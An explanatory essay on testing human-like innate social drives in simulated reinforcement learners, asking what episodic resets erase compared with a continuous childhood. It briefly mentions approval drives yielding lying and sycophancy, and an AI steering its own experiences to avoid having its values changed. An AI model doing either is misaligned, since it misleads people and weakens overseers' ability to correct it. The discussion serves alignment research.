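# Whether episodic training can substitute for a continuous childhood in testing innate social drives

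## What is being tested, and what does a reset erase?

People are born with some likes and dislikes. They dislike pain, they like food when they are hungry, and quite early on they care whether the people around them are pleased with them. A few researchers in AI safety, the field that tries to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, think these social drives could be a starting point for machines that treat people decently. They want to work out what the drives consist of, code them into a simulated learning agent, and see what the agent comes to value after some time among others.

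That last step is an experiment, and its designers must decide how long it runs without a break. Episodic training divides the agent's experience into short episodes, each ending in a reset that returns some part of the simulation to an earlier state. It takes fewer resources than a continuous childhood, which is a single uninterrupted run in which the agent, its companions and the world all keep their history. Whether episodes can substitute for a childhood depends on what the reset erases, and people use "reset" for several different operations.

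### Reinforcement learning

Both versions of the experiment use reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error. At each step the agent is in some state (where it is, who is nearby, what it is holding) and picks an action. The agent then enters a new state and receives a reward, which is a positive or negative number. The agent's rule for picking actions is its policy, and training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward. In most current systems the policy is a neural network, and what the agent has learned is stored in the network's weights, the numbers that training changes.

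"Add up to more" needs an end point. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, give the two standard answers. In the episodic version the interaction stops after at most H steps, and the value of a policy is the reward one can expect in total up to then:

r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + … (stopping at step H)

In the continuing version nothing stops the interaction. A discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards so that the endless sum stays finite:

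r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for a little over a third of an immediate one, and a reward 500 steps away for less than one per cent. As a rule of thumb, the agent's effective horizon, or roughly how far ahead rewards affect its decisions, is 1/(1 − γ) steps, which is 100 here. Many systems use both a discount factor and episodes, in which case the shorter limit applies. If the episode ends at step 50, an event that would have come at step 51 adds nothing to the discounted sum of rewards, whatever the discount factor.

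### Innate drives and acquired values

Programmers write the reward function, the rule that determines when reward is given. Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher at the research organisation Astera, thinks that evolution did something similar. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), he divides the brain into a "Learning Subsystem", which includes the cortex and starts out more or less random, and a "Steering Subsystem", the hypothalamus and brainstem, whose circuits are genetically specified. The innate drives are in the Steering Subsystem and serve as the reward function.

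A person's desires are distinct from their innate drives. *Social drives 1* (Byrnes, 2025) describes a desire as a learned concept that was active just before a reward arrived and that now seems good in its own right. Byrnes gives the examples of world peace, which no gene encodes, and a nap.

An innate drive is a built-in source of reward or aversion that is present before learning. A drive specification is an explicit rule, in code or mathematics, that sets when and how strongly the drive produces reward. The learner is the simulated agent that starts out with such a rule, and its acquired values are the things it comes to seek or avoid after experience. Researchers write the specification, but they can only find out the acquired values by running the learner and observing its behavior.

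According to Byrnes, desires persist only as long as they track a real pattern in the rewards, and the brain promptly unlearns them when they stop doing so. If the same is true of artificial learners, their acquired values keep changing for as long as they keep learning, which makes those values harder to study. A researcher who trains a learner, freezes its weights and then measures its behaviour sees only the values it had when the weights were frozen.

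### Byrnes's two candidate drives

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes (2026) is interested in human drives because humans sometimes turn out compassionate, helpful and inclined to follow norms, and their reward function is part of the reason. He is concerned with "brain-like AGI", a hypothetical future AI that learns the way he believes the cortex does. He expects such a system to be a ruthless optimizer by default, and he considers the choice of reward function the most important place to intervene. He would leave out some parts of human nature, such as teenage angst and bloodlust.

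He is most interested in two drives. He describes Sympathy Reward as positive when someone I regard as a friend seems to be feeling pleasure, and negative when the friend seems to be feeling displeasure. Approval Reward works the same way but also requires that the friend be thinking about me. If I hear that a friend enjoyed a meal across town, I get Sympathy Reward. If the friend looks up at me while enjoying a meal I cooked, I get Approval Reward.

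Byrnes traces both to a single hypothesized circuit with a setting for friend or enemy. When the setting is enemy, the effect reverses, so the other person's suffering feels good. He would leave the enemy setting out of an AI, most simply by fixing the setting at "friend". The circuit also gives more weight to a person's feelings the more important that person seems. All this is conjecture about the brain, and Byrnes wrote in the discussion under *Social drives 2* (2025) that, as far as he knows, scientists have not yet identified the neuron groups for the friend-or-enemy setting.

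Approval Reward is the harder of the two to reason about. *Social drives 2* derives from it a desire to help, a desire to be admired, a habit of following the norms of people one admires, and pride, which Byrnes explains as the small reward a person gets from imagining how friends would react. The same drive also produces sugar-coating, lying, jockeying for credit and sycophancy. Sympathy Reward can also lead to good or bad behavior, because a friend's suffering is unpleasant to notice and a person can end the unpleasantness by helping or by looking away. The main reason to run an experiment is that a drive specification that looks kind is compatible with opposite acquired values. Byrnes doubts that a learner would discover honest ways of winning approval before sneaky ones.

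Pride also complicates the question of how long a learner's horizon must be. Byrnes (2025), in *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, considers an 18-year-old who takes a chemistry class in order to become a doctor in 15 years. He thinks it absurd to explain this by a discount factor very close to 1, since the student has never experienced the reward of being a doctor and so can't have learned from it. He argues that the student is motivated by immediate approval, real or imagined, for being the sort of person who is on the way to medicine. If he is right, a learner with a short effective horizon could still carry out long plans, provided its drive generates reward from imagined approval, which most reward functions in use today do not.

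In the same essay, Byrnes explains why nobody can run the test by observing existing AI. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, show some approval-seeking behaviour, but they learned from human writing, so they have the results of other people's childhoods second-hand. An agent that learns by reinforcement will have no Approval Reward unless its programmers put it in the source code, and Byrnes says we do not yet know how to do that.

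The learner forms its own concepts as it learns, so a programmer cannot write "reward the learner when its caregiver is pleased with it". No one knows in advance which pattern of activity inside the network will come to stand for the caregiver. Byrnes (revised 2025), in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, works through a simpler case, the gosling that follows its mother. He supposes that a crude innate detector flags anything mother-like during a window 13 to 16 hours after hatching, and that this flag trains a small predictor to recognise that object. When the window closes, the predictor stops changing, and the innate circuit then rewards the gosling for staying near whatever the predictor picks out. He offers this as practice in thinking about the algorithms and admits that he has not read deeply in the literature on imprinting. On this design, part of the drive is itself learned,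 so a reset that wiped what the learner has learned would also wipe its ability to tell whose approval counts.

Byrnes concedes at the end of the 2026 *Notes* that they fall very far short of a fleshed-out plan with a list of assumptions and a test protocol for each one. He also warns that human social drives have always operated together with a human body, a human culture and growth at human speed, so one cannot assume that the same drives will produce the same behaviour without them. If he is right, the upbringing is part of what such a protocol would test.

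### A simulated child

For example, a small simulated house and yard could contain a learner (the child), a caregiver, an older peer and a younger peer, along with toys, food and a few things that break. The child starts with an approval drive and no knowledge. The drive in this example is simplified, and much cruder than Byrnes's circuit. Its output at each step is a sum over the companions who are paying attention to the child. Each companion contributes their current feeling, from −1 (furious) to +1 (delighted), multiplied by how much they matter to the child. In this example, that weight is 1.0 for the caregiver, 0.8 for the older peer and 0.4 for the younger peer.

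Now the child takes the younger peer's toy while nobody is looking, so the approval drive produces nothing. Two hundred steps later, the younger peer has missed the toy and complained, and the caregiver turns to the child with a feeling of −0.9. Discounted back to the moment of the theft, that scolding is worth about −0.12 if γ is 0.99 and about −0.74 if γ is 0.999. If the episode ends after 100 steps, the scolding never happens, so it is worth zero under either discount factor. A learner trained only on such episodes never experiences disapproval for unseen theft.

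In a simulation, the program can look up the caregiver's feeling as a stored number, which avoids the problem of concepts that the gosling example was meant to address. A good result with this child would therefore be evidence about the rule, but much weaker evidence about any version that has to infer real people's feelings.

### Four things a reset can erase

Suppose the simulation resets just after the theft. Most obviously, the reset erases the state of the world. The toy is back with its owner, a broken cup is whole again, and everyone is back where they started. Nearly every episodic setup erases at least this much.

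A reset usually also clears the learner's short-term memory, though some designers carry it over from one episode to the next. This memory holds details of specific events, such as which child took a toy that morning. In some networks it is an internal state that changes from step to step, and in others it is a stretch of recent text or observations that the network rereads before each action.

Ordinary training resets the world thousands or millions of times but keeps the learned weights, which is how the agent gets better. These weights hold skills, habits, expectations about how people tend to react, and the acquired values that the experiment is about. So "episodic" need not mean that the learner forgets. Pan and colleagues describe learning across a series of tasks as a repeated update that produces the next model from the previous model, the new data, and any stored extras such as records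 of past experience. But a child trained this way has no continuous life history. Its weights have absorbed many short lives that all began in much the same way, and none of those lives continued after a reset.

Even if its weights are never reset, a neural network is prone to catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new tasks ruins its performance on old ones. Researchers measure this by comparing the network's score on a task right after training on it with its score on the same task at the end of the whole series of tasks. An uninterrupted childhood therefore does not prove that an agent has retained its early lessons.

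A reset can also erase the companions' memory of the learner. If the younger peer forgets the theft overnight, the child has no reputation to repair and no one to avoid. This affects an approval drive more than it would affect hunger, because the reward depends on what others think of the child, which in turn depends on what they remember.

It also matters whether a reset erases the companions' weights. A reader of *Social drives 2* objected that an approval drive could not get people to start enforcing norms, because punishing a liar wins approval only if onlookers already take punishment as a sign that the punisher values honesty, and at first nobody does. Byrnes replied that people first get angry when somebody makes their life worse, and everyone then notices that anger goes with disapproval. After that, showing anger at a liar can impress people who admire honesty. If this is right,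 norm enforcement needs companions who have already learned to read anger. Peers could still enforce norms if they only forgot the child each night, but not if their weights were newly initialized.

The arrangements below run from the most erasing to the least.

| Arrangement | State of the world | Learner's short-term memory | Learner's weights | Companions' memory of the learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
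| Full reset | erased | erased | erased | erased |
| Usual episodic training | erased | erased | kept | erased |
| Episodes with carried-over memory | erased | kept | kept | erased |
| Episodes with lasting companions | erased | kept | kept | kept |
| Continuous childhood | kept | kept | kept | kept |

A full reset after every short episode would erase everything the child had learned, so it belongs between whole runs, when a researcher wants to start again with the same drive and see whether the outcome repeats. There are sixteen possible combinations of what to erase and what to keep, and some have odd results. For instance, resetting the child's weights but not the peers' memories can leave a new child with a bad reputation from before the reset.

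### What people have tried so far

Very little published work puts human-like social drives into simulated learners, and almost none of it bears on resets. The closest to a direct attempt is a small volunteer project, announced in *Brain-like AGI project "aintelope"* (2022). Three people from Hamburg took up Byrnes's call to reverse-engineer social instincts. They had a toy world, a simple learning agent and a list of more than 60 candidate instincts, and they hoped to show that a few instincts could shape prosocial behaviour in groups. They planned to work next on food and basic social cues, and their listed aims do not include comparing restarted and continuous lives. *aintelope project update* (2024) reports that the team was working on agents with several instincts at once and wanted faster feedback during development.

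Volkmer and Alsabah (2022), in *Group cohesion in multi-agent scenarios as an emergent behavior*, got further with social behaviour by giving simulated agents built-in needs for affiliation, certainty and competence, using a model of the mind called PSI. The agents became altruistic toward their own group and adversarial toward outsiders, which is a useful caution against assuming that a friendly-sounding drive produces only friendly behaviour. Cannell (2022), in *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need*, makes the more ambitious proposal of simulating whole societies, in which researchers would try out designs for altruistic agents and keep the ones that work. The paper doesn't measure what a restart does to an agent's values.

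So most of the evidence has to come from elsewhere. Research on reinforcement learning can show how resets and short horizons affect artificial agents, though those agents seldom have social drives. Studies of animal rearing and child development examine real social drives and childhoods, but their subjects cannot be reset. Medical statisticians have long dealt with a similar problem in trials that measure something early and cheap (a surrogate measure) instead of the late outcome that doctors care about.

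## What can short episodes show about a social drive?

A drive specification turns a situation into a number, so a researcher doesn't need a childhood to build the situation, read the number and compare it with the right answer.

A test lasting one simulation step can show whether the drive ignores people who aren't paying attention to the child. Suppose the caregiver in the simulated house is mildly pleased (+0.5) and watching the child, the older peer is annoyed (−0.5) and also watching, and the younger peer is furious (−1) but facing the other way. The drive should output 1.0 × 0.5 + 0.8 × (−0.5) = +0.1. If it outputs −0.3, the younger peer has added 0.4 × (−1), which means the programmer forgot to check who is paying attention.

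Byrnes's proposed circuit has more parts, but a researcher could separate them in the same way. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* describes innate detectors that respond to things like faces and voices and turn on a signal meaning roughly "I am thinking of another person". While that signal is on, the circuit treats whatever feeling the brain is representing as the other person's. A brief jump in arousal determines how much weight that feeling gets. The researcher could replace the person with a doll, change the friend-or-enemy setting, or raise the arousal, and check that only the expected part of the output changes.

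*Social drives 1* lists several ways sympathy can go wrong. A learner may feel no sympathy because it is attending to something else, notices the sufferer but doesn't register a person, classes the sufferer as an enemy, or wrongly thinks the sufferer is fine. It may feel too little because the sufferer seems unimportant. People also feel sympathy for things that can't suffer, such as teddy bears. Each of these faults can be staged in an episode of a few dozen steps.

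Short episodes also help with the harder task of finding out what a learner picks up from a drive. A single life contains one caregiver and one first friend, so if the child turns out unkind, nobody can tell whether the drive, the friend or bad luck caused it. With short episodes, which also cost less, a researcher can train twenty learners with the drive and twenty without it, keep everything else the same, and compare the two groups.

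The companions can also follow a script, reacting to the same act in the same way every time, so differences between two learners come from the learners or from chance. A scripted companion also has no history with the learner for a reset to erase. In *The SocialAI School*, Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2023) present a set of small grid worlds based on experiments from child psychology. One tests whether a learner that has learned to follow a pointing gesture still follows it in a new setting. Another recreates a study in which two partners swap roles. They argue that isolated scenes with scripted peers are a promising first step, but do not claim that such scenes are enough to produce a socially competent agent.

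### Empathy through shared bodily needs

*Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025) is the clearest recent example of a matched comparison. It uses a minimal version of an experiment on food sharing in capuchin monkeys. One agent, the Possessor, has access to food. The other, the Partner, has no access to food and cannot act. Each agent's energy is either High or Low, and High energy drops to Low with probability 0.1 at every step. The Possessor can eat, which sets its own energy to High, or pass the food, which sets the Partner's to High. If either agent stays Low for ten steps in a row, the episode ends and the world restarts with random energy levels.

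The Possessor's reward comes from reducing a quantity that measures how far its body is from the desired state. This quantity is −ln 0.95, or about 0.05, when its energy is High and −ln 0.05, or about 3.00, when its energy is Low. Yoshida and Man compared four versions of the Possessor:

- It cares only about its own energy and cannot see the Partner's.
- It can see the Partner's energy but still cares only about its own.
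- It cannot see the Partner's energy, but half of the Partner's need is added to its own.
- It both sees the Partner's energy and shares half of the need.

Suppose the Possessor is High and the Partner is Low. Passing the food gives the Possessor a one-in-ten chance of going Low, an expected loss of about 0.29. A selfish Possessor gets nothing in return, so it should always eat. A Possessor that carries half of the Partner's need gains about 1.47 from passing, far more than the expected loss.

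Over 20 runs per condition, with episodes capped at 2,000 steps, the two selfish learners rarely kept both agents alive for long, and seeing the Partner's hunger made no real difference. Both learners with the shared need learned to keep the pair alive. The one that couldn't see the Partner's energy passed food constantly as a precaution, while the one that could see it passed food mainly when the Partner was Low.

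In two larger worlds, helping also depended on the shared need. In one, both agents roam a field, and at each step an agent has a 1-in-2,000 chance of an accident that leaves it unable to move until the other feeds it.

The resets in the food-sharing task restored the world but kept the learned weights, as is usual in episodic training. That is enough to support the causal claim, since the four versions differed only in what the Possessor saw and what it cared about. The task doesn't show anything about loyalty, because the Partner has no actions or memory and so can't return a favour or resent a refusal.

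### Fairness drives and their short memories

A larger group of experiments gives agents a built-in dislike of unequal outcomes. Economists proposed this "inequity aversion" to explain human behaviour, and in 2018 Hughes and colleagues adapted it for reinforcement learners. The current work builds on their version. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) sets it out in two steps. Each agent has a running tally of recent rewards:

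tally now = γλ × (tally one step ago) + (reward now)

Here γ is the discount factor and λ is a second number that controls how quickly old rewards fade. The drive then adjusts the agent's reward by comparing tallies:

adjusted reward = own reward − α × (average amount by which others are ahead) − β × (average amount by which the agent is ahead)

If two agents have tallies of 6 and 2, with α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, the one behind loses 2 points at that step and the one ahead loses 1. The two penalties also affect behavior differently. According to *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026), the dislike of being ahead is what makes an agent take its share of work that benefits everyone, such as cleaning.

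Researchers test these drives with controls that would be hard to arrange in a single life. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) gives agents a drive that combines altruism with fairness and compares them with purely selfish agents, agents that maximise the group's average reward, and inequity-averse agents. The selfish and group-minded agents use the same standard learning algorithm, so comparing them isolates the effect of the reward. Other researchers are adding new emotions. *Calibrating Artificial Guilt* (2026), for example, uses a guilt-like reward to encourage prosocial behaviour.

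The four kinds of reset don't cover a problem with the tally, which is part of the drive itself. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* restarts the tally at the beginning of every episode, so each agent starts with no record of who has been doing better.

How much a reset matters depends on how long the tally would otherwise have lasted. If γλ is 0.96, half of a reward's weight is gone after 17 steps and less than 2 per cent is left after 100, so a reset every 1,000 steps erases almost nothing. If γλ is 0.999, more than a third of the weight is still there after 1,000 steps, so the reset erases a substantial part of the tally. Short episodes can therefore test a fairness drive with a short memory quite well, but they would misrepresent one meant to track who has done their share over months.

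The volunteer project aintelope, which has a much longer list of instincts, also aimed to test whether agents with instincts need less training than those without. The team had run experiments on faster learning by early 2024, but its progress report from then includes no measurements of helping, fairness or any other social behaviour. Its results therefore can't yet answer questions about drives or resets.

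Most of the fairness experiments also simplify the drive's task by giving each agent the others' rewards as numbers. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* tries to get cooperation without that information, and any drive meant for real people would also have to work without it.

### When a good drive fails the test

An innate drive has to act through concepts that the learner forms for itself, which Byrnes calls the symbol grounding problem. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, he imagines an acquaintance, Rita, making a remark about politics that implies she thinks he is stupid. To feel hurt, he needs to know who Rita is and what the remark implies. He still treats symbol grounding as the main difficulty in the May 2026 version of *Neuroscience of human social instincts*.

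A learner without those concepts would get no reward or punishment from Rita's remark, even if its approval drive worked correctly. A researcher who tested it at that stage would record a failure and might discard a good specification.

A learner probably acquires the necessary concepts in a certain order. A reader who was preparing simulations of this kind sketched one such order in a comment under Byrnes's essay. In this sketch, a baby responds to eyes and voices, and from this learns the idea of an agent, then of a group member, then of Rita in particular. Only then can news about Rita matter to the baby. Kovač and colleagues summarise a similar sequence from the psychologist Michael Tomasello, who holds that children begin to share goals with a partner at around nine months and to grasp the norms of a group at around three years. If artificial learners develop in anything like this order,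 a drive to follow norms would seem to have no effect during much of training.

Byrnes's sketch of fear of strangers shows how the type of reset can determine the result. When a young child first meets an unfamiliar adult, an innate detector registers an adult, the child's learned predictions are not reassuring, and the child is afraid. At the second meeting the child expects to be afraid, but this time the adult stays and plays, nothing bad happens, and the fear fades. By the third meeting the child expects to have fun and is relaxed from the start.

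Suppose a researcher wants to check that the fear fades when it should. The three meetings can take place in separate episodes, and the fear will fade, if each reset restores the room but keeps the child's weights. If each reset also wipes the weights, every meeting will be the child's first. It will be afraid of everyone, including its caregiver, and the researcher will conclude that the drive is broken.

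In Yoshida and Man's second set of experiments, the drive's reward depends on something the Possessor has to learn. The Possessor can no longer read the Partner's energy directly. It sees only an "expression", a list of five numbers that a fixed network produces from the Partner's internal state. The Possessor has the same fixed network, so it can learn to infer its own states from its own expressions and then apply what it has learned to the Partner. Helping developed as the Possessor got better at this decoding. Early in training, the same drive would have been responding to little more than noise, so a test at that point would probably have missed it.

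Before testing the drive, a researcher can check whether the decoder has learned to read expressions at all by measuring its average error on the Possessor's own states. With a less transparent learner, one could train a small classifier on the network's internal activity to see whether the network distinguishes pleased companions from angry ones. If it doesn't, the learner's indifference to the difference is no evidence against the drive. Yoshida and Man gave both agents identical expression networks, but a decoder that reads its owner accurately could still misread a companion who expresses feelings differently.

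A learner may also have the concept but lack the skill. In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, Koster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) simulated groups whose members had to learn both to follow rules and to enforce them. Adding a "silly rule", one that can be broken without material harm, helped the group because it gave the agents more practice at enforcement, which made them better at enforcing the important rules. A test world with only the important rules might have provided too little practice, making a drive to uphold norms look weaker than it was.

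### When a pass misleads

A successful test can also be wrong, and the best examples come from "digital twin" experiments. Researchers use a video-game engine to copy the controlled conditions in which real animals grew up in a study, then raise artificial animals there.

*Parallel development of social preferences in fish and machines* (McGraw, Lee and Wood, 2023) repeats a zebrafish study with artificial fish. The real fish had spent several months with companions of one colour type and came to prefer that type, whatever their own colour. The artificial version had four blue fish in one tank and four orange fish in another. They lived through 1,000 episodes of 1,000 steps each. At the start of each episode, the fish returned to the centre of their tank, facing a random direction, but kept their learned weights.

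McGraw and colleagues then froze the weights and gave each fish a choice between a blue group and an orange group, in 1,000 trials of 3,000 steps. On average the fish spent 85.9 per cent of the time near the familiar colour, against 50 per cent by chance. But no fish was near that average. Three spent only 55 to 63 per cent of the time with their own group, so the other five must have been close to 100. All eight had the same learning algorithm and differed only in their random starting weights and their experiences. Eight fish from two shared tanks are too few to show how often either outcome occurs.

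These fish had no social drive, but their behavior in the choice test alone could be mistaken for an innate drive to be with their own kind. They were rewarded for curiosity, earning more when their predictions about what they would see next were wrong. Other fish were the least predictable things in the tank, so the learners became interested in them. A test of a real social drive therefore needs a control group with the drive removed, or researchers may mistake the effects of something else for the drive's.

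Short episodes make such controls easy. An earlier study, *Development of collective behavior in newborn artificial agents* (Lee, Wood and Wood, 2021), trained groups of ten artificial birds and measured how closely they gathered, on a scale where 0 means tightly clustered and about 1 means randomly scattered. Birds raised together scored 0.40 and birds raised alone scored 1.19. In a separate comparison, birds with very weak curiosity did not group, but those with moderate or strong curiosity did. These comparisons show that both companions and curiosity mattered, which nobody could have learned from one uninterrupted life.

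Both studies kept the weights from one episode to the next and restored the animals' positions. Neither gave the learner or its companions a network with a memory of past events, so there was no such memory to erase. The animals could learn that a certain kind of companion was interesting, but they couldn't remember what one companion had done to them, so the findings are about a preference for a type rather than a friendship. The method is still in use, and Wood (2026) described it at a conference in March as a way to test models of the brain under the same conditions as newborn animals.

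Freezing the weights is a bigger problem for drawing conclusions about a childhood. Both teams say the preference depends on it. A curious fish that never stops learning should eventually find its companions predictable and lose interest, so McGraw and colleagues expect it would probably not develop a preference for its group. They compare the cut-off in learning to the short period after hatching when real birds form attachments. The comparison is reasonable, but the experimenters imposed the cut-off. In a continuous childhood without one, the same drive might lead to the opposite result.

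*Social drives 1* gives a more general reason why good behaviour can disappear with further training. In Byrnes's example, a learner's drive punishes it when a spider is in view, but not when a spider is nearby and out of sight. At first the learner will avoid both situations because they resemble each other. With experience it will learn that only the first brings punishment and stop minding the second, so it will be able to avoid punishment by closing its eyes.

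The same could happen with a child who feels bad when it sees a peer cry. Early on, it might also avoid making the peer cry in the next room, and a test then would suggest that it cares about the peer. After another hundred thousand steps, it may have learned that the peer's crying in the next room brings no punishment. Byrnes's solution is to let the drive itself generalise, so that merely believing the peer is unhappy produces a real punishment. A tester can look for the difference by repeating the next-room scene at several points in training and checking whether the child still avoids making the peer cry.

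Even a correct circuit can lead to different values depending on which scenes the designer chooses. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes argues that the same circuit produces mostly a wish for admiration if it fires mainly when other people are looking at you, and mostly compassion if it fires mainly when they aren't. If every episode opens with a companion turning to face the learner, the learner may become an approval-seeker, and a researcher could easily attribute this to the drive when the choice of scenes caused it.

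In *My AGI safety research* (2025), Byrnes says he plans to work out in 2026 what anyone can test in advance. His biggest worry is that these instincts may depend on human conditions, including a balance of power, that would have to last as long as the agent runs, not only during training. A scene with two scripted peers can show that the approval drive has the right sign, but not how a learner with that drive behaves once it no longer needs anyone's approval.

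## Does the order of experience change what a learner comes to value?

Suppose two copies of the simulated child have the same approval drive and the same companions. One spends a happy week with the younger peer and then quarrels with it, while the other has the quarrel first. If the two children come to value different things because of the order, their learning is path dependent. If order makes no difference, a researcher can cut a childhood into short episodes and shuffle them without changing what the child comes to value.

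### When order makes no difference

The best reason to expect that order won't matter is a theorem about Q-learning, a simple kind of reinforcement learning. A Q-learner keeps a table with one entry for every combination of a state and an action. Each entry estimates the total discounted reward the learner will get if it takes that action in that state and then acts as well as it can. After every step the learner corrects one entry:

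new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (reward + γ × best estimate in the next state)

The learning rate α, a number between 0 and 1, determines how far the estimate moves. Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that the table converges to the correct values with probability 1, whatever numbers it held at the start. Their proof needs these conditions:

- The world has a finite number of states and actions, and its rules never change. Rewards stay within some limit.
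- The learner tries every action in every state infinitely many times.
- The learning rates for each entry shrink at the right speed. They must add up to infinity, while their squares add up to a finite number.
- The learner stores its estimates in a table, with a separate entry for each case.

A learning rate of 1/n on the nth try meets the third condition. If an action brings only an immediate reward, the estimate is then a plain average of the rewards, which doesn't depend on their order. After a thousand reactions, the first scolding has a weight of one thousandth in that average.

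Watkins and Dayan use "episode" to mean a single step, and they point out that a step need not begin where the last one ended. Under their theorem, a researcher could move the child somewhere else after every action, and the table would still converge to the same values.

A single life breaks most of these conditions. It is finite, and parts of it can't be repeated if the child does something irreversible. The child's companions also learn, so the reward for approaching the older peer depends on what happened between them last week. A programmer could restore fixed rules by including the companions' memories in the state. But those memories keep growing, so the same state would hardly ever occur twice, and the child could not try every action in it even once.

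A neural network doesn't keep separate entries as a table does, so what the child learns about one peer also shifts its expectations of the other. Watkins showed in 1989 that Q-learning may fail to converge without a table.

The learning rate α determines how much weight early experiences keep. If α were 1/n² instead of 1/n, the first reaction would keep half of the total weight however many reactions followed. Sensitive periods in animals and children may have a similar effect. With a constant rate of 0.1, an experience loses half its weight after about seven more tries, so recent events dominate.

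Watkins and Dayan note that there can be more than one optimal policy, so the theorem doesn't determine whom the child will befriend, even when all its conditions hold. If two peers are equally warm, always visiting the first is as good as always visiting the second, and a learner could end up with either habit.

Episodic training brings a learner closer to the theorem's conditions. Varying the starting positions makes the learner try things it would otherwise have avoided, and resetting its companions keeps the rules of the world fixed. If a researcher then finds that order has no effect, that may only be a result of the resets.

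### Choosing whom to visit

In ordinary life, what a child does today affects what it experiences tomorrow. The Pólya urn, a standard model from probability theory, shows how much difference this can make.

Suppose the child has two equally friendly peers, A and B, and keeps a count for each, starting at one. It visits each peer with probability proportional to that peer's count. Every visit is warm and adds one to the count of the peer visited. The first visit is equally likely to go to either peer, but if it goes to A, the counts become 2 and 1, and the next visit goes to A with probability 2/3.

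In a long life, A's share of the visits settles at a lasting value, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Early visits strongly influence this value. The peer who gets the first visit ends up with the majority in three lives out of four. If eight of the first ten visits go to A, A's lasting share will be about 0.75, give or take 0.12.

Half of all long-lived children will give one of the peers more than three quarters of their visits. But if a researcher stops the child after ten visits, erases its counts, and does this 1,000 times, A's average share will be about 0.5, give or take 0.01, which makes the child look even-handed.

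The researcher could notice the problem by looking at the spread as well as the average. All ten visits will go to A in about 91 of the 1,000 episodes, and none will in about another 91. If the child chose each visit by tossing a fair coin, each of these outcomes would occur in only about one episode. The researcher could infer from the spread that early visits influence later ones, but ten visits are too few to show whether the resulting preference would last.

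This result also depends on what the reset erases. If the child stores its counts in its learned weights and the reset restores only the world, as in usual episodic training, the 1,000 episodes form one life of 10,000 visits, so the average could be anything. A single continuous childhood wouldn't show how often the same drive leads to A or to B either, so the researcher needs to run several childhoods.

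Most reinforcement learners also make some choices at random so that they keep exploring. If the child decided one visit in twenty by a fair coin toss, A's share would eventually return to 0.5 in every life, but very slowly. On average, about 71 per cent of any imbalance present after ten visits would remain after 10,000.

A capable learner could also choose its experiences to protect its values. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes calls this "deliberate incomplete exploration" and gives the example of avoiding cigarettes because he doesn't want to become addicted. An AI that understood its own training might likewise avoid situations that would change what it wants. Whether that is good or bad depends on the values it already has. The child in the simulated house is far too simple to do this, so we can't learn from testing it how much the order of experience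 would matter for a more capable system.

### After one bad encounter

All the visits in the urn example are pleasant. Bad experiences can have a more lopsided effect. Denrell and March (2001) named this the hot stove effect in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a hot one again, or on a cold one.

Suppose the younger peer is usually good company but is in a terrible mood when the child first meets it. The child then expects the peer to be unpleasant and stays away, so it never learns otherwise. If the peer had been unusually cheerful, the child would have gone back, seen the peer on ordinary days and corrected its opinion. Learning by experience therefore corrects impressions that are too good but leaves many that are too bad uncorrected.

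Denrell (2005), in *Why Most People Disapprove of Me*, applied this to impressions of people. Negative first impressions last longer than positive ones because they make another meeting less likely. A negative impression is more likely to change when people see each other often regardless of how they feel. Denrell suggests this could explain part of the bias against outsiders, whom people can avoid more easily than their colleagues and neighbours.

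A child can form a biased belief about a peer just by reducing contact, without avoiding the peer completely. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, works through a case in which a learner only reduces its contact. The true average payoff is zero, with a standard deviation of 1. The learner takes two samples, then ten more if their average is positive and only one more if it is negative. It then averages all its samples.

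If the first two samples average +1, the expected final average is 1/6, because ten new samples dilute them. If they average −1, it is −2/3, because only one new sample follows. Over all possible starts, the expected final average is −0.141, and 58.7 per cent of learners end up with a negative average. The learner averages its samples correctly at every step, and the bias comes only from letting the first two determine how many more it takes. The bias fades if the learner keeps sampling, but a child that has stopped visiting altogether gets no new samples.

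Denrell shows that this problem partly persists for more rational learners, who use Bayes' rule and so take sample size into account. In the standard case of bell-shaped distributions, most of them end up with too low an opinion if a good first impression leads them to sample more. Their opinions are still right on average, because a few large overestimates balance many small underestimates.

*Hot Stove Effect*, Denrell's own summary of the research, cites evidence for the effect in people. This includes work on why people underestimate how far they can trust others. It also includes a study by Dittmar and Duchin, in which senior managers who had worked at firms that went bankrupt or suffered other financial shocks later borrowed and invested less.

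Results are more hopeful when people interact repeatedly with the same partner. In a trust game, one player hands over money, the experimenter multiplies it, and the partner decides how much to give back. *Trust learning in the repeated trust game* (Duncan, Sganzerla and colleagues, 2025) pooled 68 studies of repeated play with the same partner, with more than 8,000 participants. The partner's rate of giving back was by far the strongest influence on how trust changed. Information about a partner's morals before the game could affect how much people learned, but whether the partner belonged to their own group did not.

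This does not contradict the hot stove effect, because the experimenters kept presenting the same partner. All the rounds also took place on one day. The child in the yard can avoid a peer for good because no experimenter keeps bringing them back together.

A bad start can also affect learning even when the learner doesn't avoid further contact. In *Effects of Direct Social Experience on Trust Decisions and Neural Reward Circuitry* (2012), participants had good or bad experiences with partners before playing a trust game with them. They then learned more readily from outcomes that matched their first impression, such as losses with the bad partner, so more contact would correct such an impression only slowly.

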